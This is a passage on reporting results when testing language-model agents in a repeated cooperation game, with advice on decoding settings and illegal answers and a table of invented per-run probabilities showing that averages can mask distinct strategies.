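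Researchers should report the decoding settings next to the results, including the temperature and any limits on which tokens the software can sample. They should also give illegal answers their own column and explain whether they discarded them, repeated the prompt or counted them separately. Foster decided in advance to test the open models only at temperatures where at least 95 per cent of initial replies were valid.

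The next table uses invented probabilities, in per cent, for five agents with the same reward to show why the results for each run matter. The cooperation columns cover only legal answers and, to keep the example short, group the outcomes by the opponent's last move.

| Run | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Illegal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 96 | 2 | 0 |
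| 3 | 97 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 100 | 98 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

None of these agents comes close to choosing evenly between cooperating and defecting in either state. Three copy their opponent, one almost always cooperates and one almost always defects, so against a random opponent they would cooperate about 50 per cent of the time on average.
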